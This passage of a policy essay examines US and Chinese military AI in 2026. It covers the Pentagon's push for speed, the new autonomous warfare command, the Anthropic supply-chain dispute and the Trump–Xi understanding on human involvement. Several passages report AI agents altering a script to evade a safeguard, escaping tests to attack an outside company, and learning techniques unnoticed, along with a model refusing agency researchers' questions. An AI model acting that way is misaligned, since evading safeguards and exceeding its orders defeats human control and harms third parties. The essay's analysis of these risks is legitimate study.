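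Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected a week later in a letter to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Gallego (2026) began with the danger to American servicemembers and asked how the department would protect them if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. He warned specifically of friendly fire. A legislator was therefore applying the argument from blowback to AI weapons before any of the summer's incidents. He wanted protections in the new rule but did not ask the Pentagon to give up the weapons.

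The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the revision. The order shows that the White House regarded at least some of the safeguards as an obstacle. But the Pentagon could eventually use an annual review to tighten the rule after a bad year.

### Speed as policy

Under Hegseth, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda on 9 January to speed up its use of AI, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. In a passage quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

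The defence secretary's sentence is ambiguous. Hegseth may have meant that he would rather risk misaligned AI than delay. But in a large bureaucracy "alignment" often means getting offices and plans to agree, so he may have meant only that commanders should not wait for everyone to sign off. Under either reading, he told commanders that he would sooner forgive a lack of alignment than a delay.

Hegseth was clearer about testing in a speech three days later. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he listed test and evaluation among the areas where barriers now counted as "operational risks", and promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". Armies normally test equipment to reduce operational risk. Hegseth was objecting to barriers, not to testing itself, but an officer with doubts about a system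 would probably have hesitated to ask for another six months of trials.

The Pentagon's use of AI grew quickly. Its GenAI.mil platform gives staff access to commercial AI models. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, put its users at up to two million a week in September, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, compared with perhaps 80,000 people who had previously used any AI in the department. Much of this use is presumably office work, where a runaway agent is a remote worry. But two million weekly users are a large part of a workforce of about three million, and reliance on that scale would make the technology hard to give up.

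#### The new command

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous systems for all the armed services. The last new command of this kind was Space Command in 2019, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Amodei had called for slower progress on the most advanced models.

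The command does not exist yet. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Hegseth's memorandum set 1 October 2027 as the target for a path to establishing it, and its commander would need Senate confirmation. But an office with influence over spending is already operating, and the army has separate orders to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance by the 2028 fiscal year. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had set new deadlines.

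The air force's secretary, Troy Meink, also wants at least 500 uncrewed combat aircraft to fly alongside piloted ones by 2032, another 500 of a cheaper type, and thousands of one-way attack weapons for special forces, according to ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design*.

Little of this hardware needs a model like GPT-6 Astra. A drone that searches for a certain type of vehicle can hit the wrong one, but it cannot invent a fake identity or look for a way around an order. An official could be alarmed by the summer's incidents and still want all of these aircraft. The purchases are weak evidence of what the Pentagon thinks about the most advanced models, though they suggest that doubts about those models have not spread to autonomous weapons in general.

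### Caution about lethal force

Some senior officers have been more cautious than their civilian chief. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in May that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force. National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* reports that he could imagine AI helping to identify targets, as long as operators remained confident that force would be used only where they intended. Bradley set this condition while describing a future in which his forces use more AI.

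His command described more modest uses. Its officials talked about using AI to spare troops routine work, and one said it was meant to enhance an operator's judgement, not replace it. In the campaign against Iran that began in February, air force special operations used AI to prepare highly classified intelligence for release at a lower classification, so that drone operators could get it sooner. An error in that process could expose a secret source or mislead a drone crew, but people would still decide whether to fire.

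Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told the newspaper that commanders want large-scale lethal effects but also want to avoid friendly fire, civilian deaths and wrong targets. If she is right, armies have professional reasons to be careful even if they don't worry about losing control of AI. Those reasons apply much more to firing weapons than to sorting intelligence or writing code, so an army could be strict about AI in weapons and relaxed about its other uses. But an agent with access to military networks could do serious harm without controlling a weapon.

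Politicians have also warned against deferring to machines. In May, Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in the armed forces, but neither had passed by late November.

Human approval may offer little protection, however. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that it might not ensure real control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Human crews were also in the loop when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. An officer who spends two minutes on each target can check about 240 in an eight-hour shift. If software proposes hundreds a day,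 commanders who want AI's speed will be tempted to allow less time for each.

### After the summer's incidents

By late September, officials had heard about the attack on Hugging Face and seen leaders of the main AI companies call for slower AI development. The officials' public reaction is the closest thing to a test of whether real incidents make a military think AI is less useful.

Meink said that AI was a race the United States must not lose, and that winning it was probably one of the country's most important tasks. He spoke after the companies' appeals, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, which relays his remarks from Politico. On 23 September, Stanley accepted that any new technology carries risks but dismissed a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament".

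Stanley's phrase applies only to proposals that the United States stop alone. That would be a risk, as it is in most models of the race, but some of those asking for restraint wanted an agreement with China. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill to pause advanced AI on the same day, had also urged Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate an international pause. Stanley's remarks leave open what the United States would do if China stopped too, which is the question in a trust dilemma.

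Trump went further than Stanley. According to Népszava, he considered the fears unfounded because people would continue to keep advanced AI under control. Stanley accepts that there is a risk but thinks falling behind is worse, so evidence of greater danger might in principle change his mind. Trump rejects the evidence of danger itself, so he sees no risk to weigh against falling behind.

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, objected that an AI breaking loose, hacking websites and damaging systems is just as possible at the Pentagon as at any other organisation. He thought the Pentagon could be very good at assessing risk but had so far avoided doing so here. Judging by public statements, his criticism is fair, because neither Meink nor Stanley explained why a military agent would be safer than the ones that escaped from OpenAI. But the Pentagon may have studied the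 question in secret, and an opposition senator has political reasons to assume that it hasn't.

Less prominent officials were writing more careful rules. Guidance on software that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved on 31 August treats code written by AI as unverified. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes the requirements:

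- A person must review and approve any change by AI to functions that matter for security or safety.
- Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI wrote or altered.
- Teams must record which models and versions they used.
- Non-public information may go only into approved AI tools on the department's own systems.

The rules took effect on 8 September, probably too soon after the July attack to have been a response to it. They mainly address bad code and leaked secrets, but their requirement for human approval would also catch some disobedient behaviour, such as GPT-6 Astra's altering a script to get around a safeguard. The same guidance calls AI-assisted software development "a significant force multiplier", and the department was restricting the tool because it intended to use it heavily.

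### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic told the Pentagon that advanced AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, and its Claude models were running on classified systems. In negotiations over how the Pentagon could use Claude, Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

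In a public statement that February, Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough to power weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and that providing it would put American troops and civilians at risk. He did not oppose such weapons on principle. He thought they might prove critical to national defence and offered to work with the department on making the systems reliable. So even the supplier with the strongest public doubts proposed to fix the systems and restrict their use only until then. His other condition, on surveillance, was about civil liberties rather than reliability.

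The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Elected officials and commanders already answer for those decisions, and a company that can object to a use in peacetime might also object in the middle of a war. The department had some evidence for this worry. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, a problem Anthropic later resolved, and the company had asserted that one potential operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that officials feared people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

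In March Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws, barring its products from Pentagon contracts. The company sued over both designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law behind that designation defines risk more broadly and, on the majority's reading, does not require the supplier to mean any harm. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and found no connection to the company's advocacy on safety.

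The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely, because the full court has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

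#### Refusing orders and exceeding them

Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about two ways a commander could lose control of AI, both of which a useful weapon has to avoid. Anthropic feared that a weapon might do something its commander never intended, and the Pentagon feared that a model might refuse an order.

The Pentagon's behavior partly fits the argument from gas. It decided that a system it could not fully command was worth less, and it gave the system up. But it had other suppliers, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, so its doubts about one company's models led it to buy from competitors, and it did not need to consider using less AI. An army that distrusted gas in 1916 had no such alternative, because any supplier's gas would drift with the wind.

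The Pentagon also seems to have been more concerned about AI refusing orders than about AI exceeding them. It removed Claude over a contract term and the possibility that the model would refuse. Two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked an outside company, Stanley still praised the department's "great relationship with our frontier labs". The two cases aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own tests, not on military systems. Still, a model trained to do whatever its user asks would resolve the Pentagon's complaint about Claude, but it might be no better at staying within its orders.

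In November a think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon in court, using Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses to the world as a reason to distrust the company (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Anthropic estimates its losses from the exclusion at billions of dollars. Other developers may conclude that it is cheaper to keep their doubts private, and armed forces would then hear less from the people who know the models best.

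### How China defines an unacceptable weapon

China's government has repeatedly stressed controllability in its statements on military AI. In a 2021 position paper for a United Nations conference on conventional weapons, it called on states to keep weapon systems under human control and make sure people can halt them at any time. It also asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, a request presumably aimed at the United States.

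China's most concrete proposal is older. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. The paper it submitted that year defined the weapons by five characteristics:

- They carry enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes at any stage of their task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They carry out the task regardless of conditions and targets.
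- They learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond what people expected.

Critics pointed out that hardly any army would want a weapon that met China's definition, and that adding an off switch would take it outside that definition. A state could therefore sign the ban and keep everything it was building. In effect, China offered to give up only weapons that nobody could control. This fits the rule that states give up weapons of little value, and it shows that such a ban might achieve little.

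The definition looks less empty after 2026, when agents taught one another new techniques and their owner noticed them only after they had done damage. This behavior comes close to the third and fifth characteristics. The agents were not lethal, and China wrote the paper with other machines in mind, but a government that wanted to revive the proposal could now point to real systems with some of these features.

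Chinese military authors have practical doubts too. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. Their authors worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and sensors, and whether commanders could trust systems whose reasoning they could not follow. Most treated these as problems to solve on the way to using AI, much as Lushenko treats American officers' distrust. Authors in open journals may stress shortcomings to win research money.

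The People's Liberation Army's aims are similar to the Pentagon's. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's leaders may have an additional reason for caution, because their army's first duty is to obey the Communist Party, and a weapon that acted on its own would be a political problem as well as a military one. That could make them stricter about control than Washington, but it could equally lead them to spend more on making AI obedient.

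### From Lima to Shenzhen

The United States and China reached their first understanding on military AI in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently.

The statement ruled out handing a decision to a machine, which goes further than a promise to be careful. It also required few concessions. The United States had already committed in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop for such decisions, and no leader is eager to give up personal authority over a nuclear arsenal. Automating the launch would make it faster, but a country with submarines at sea hardly needs the speed, since the submarines can survive a first strike and fire later. A machine's error could also kill millions on both sides. The small benefit and the shared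 danger both favoured restraint, which is rarely true of other military uses of AI.

The Trump administration took up the subject again in September 2026. Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade talks, and Xinhua described the exchanges as candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that week, after Xi had visited the United States, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI.

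The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a November speech that the dialogue was meant to set up a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. They also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The incident channel resembles the back channel that players in RAND's exercise wanted.

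Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In another Reuters report, the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he repeated the point more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should begin without a person involved.

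The version covering any military decision would forbid a Patriot battery from firing automatically at an incoming missile, which Directive 3000.09 allows and which China would presumably want for its own air defences. The version covering only major operations would not affect automatic defences, individual drone strikes or most cyberattacks. This narrower version is surely closer to what the leaders meant, but no text exists to confirm it. VOA reports that the agreement appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

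"Involved" is just as vague. It covers both a general who spends a week on a plan that AI drafted and a lieutenant who presses a key every ten seconds. Neither country could verify from outside how involved the other's people are, because a weapon looks the same whether or not someone has to approve its shots. By Lamberth and Scharre's conditions for successful arms control, the Shenzhen understanding does well on the number of states, since there are only two, but badly on clarity and verification.

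Liao saw some value in it. He argued that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders could come to depend on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He expected AI mistakes to keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and wanted both governments to work out beforehand how an AI error could start or widen a war.

### Managing accidents while racing

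American officials have said explicitly that none of this limits the competition. When asked how the United States could cooperate with China and still win, Bessent said that the race and the rule on human involvement were two very different things, and that the country must stay ahead (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

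No one in either government has publicly offered to stop building a kind of AI, limit the computing power of a military project, or refrain from using some class of agent. The incident channel is for accidents, and shared testing methods would help both sides fix their systems. Keeping humans involved restricts how they use AI in war. All of these measures would still allow each side to build the most capable systems it can.

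Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if rules would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". By that standard, evidence of danger would have to outweigh concerns about stock market losses as well as competition with China.

The United States and the Soviet Union also began with agreements about accidents. They set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Their first treaty limiting missiles followed in 1972. The early agreements probably helped officials learn to deal with each other, but the missile limits came from separate negotiations and required satellites that could count silos, as well as a rough balance of forces. Negotiators on AI have no comparable tool for verifying limits on software.

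Crisis channels between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. An AI incident would add another difficulty, because a defence ministry that told a rival it had lost control of its secret cyber agents would also reveal what those agents could do, and the rival might well respond by building its own.
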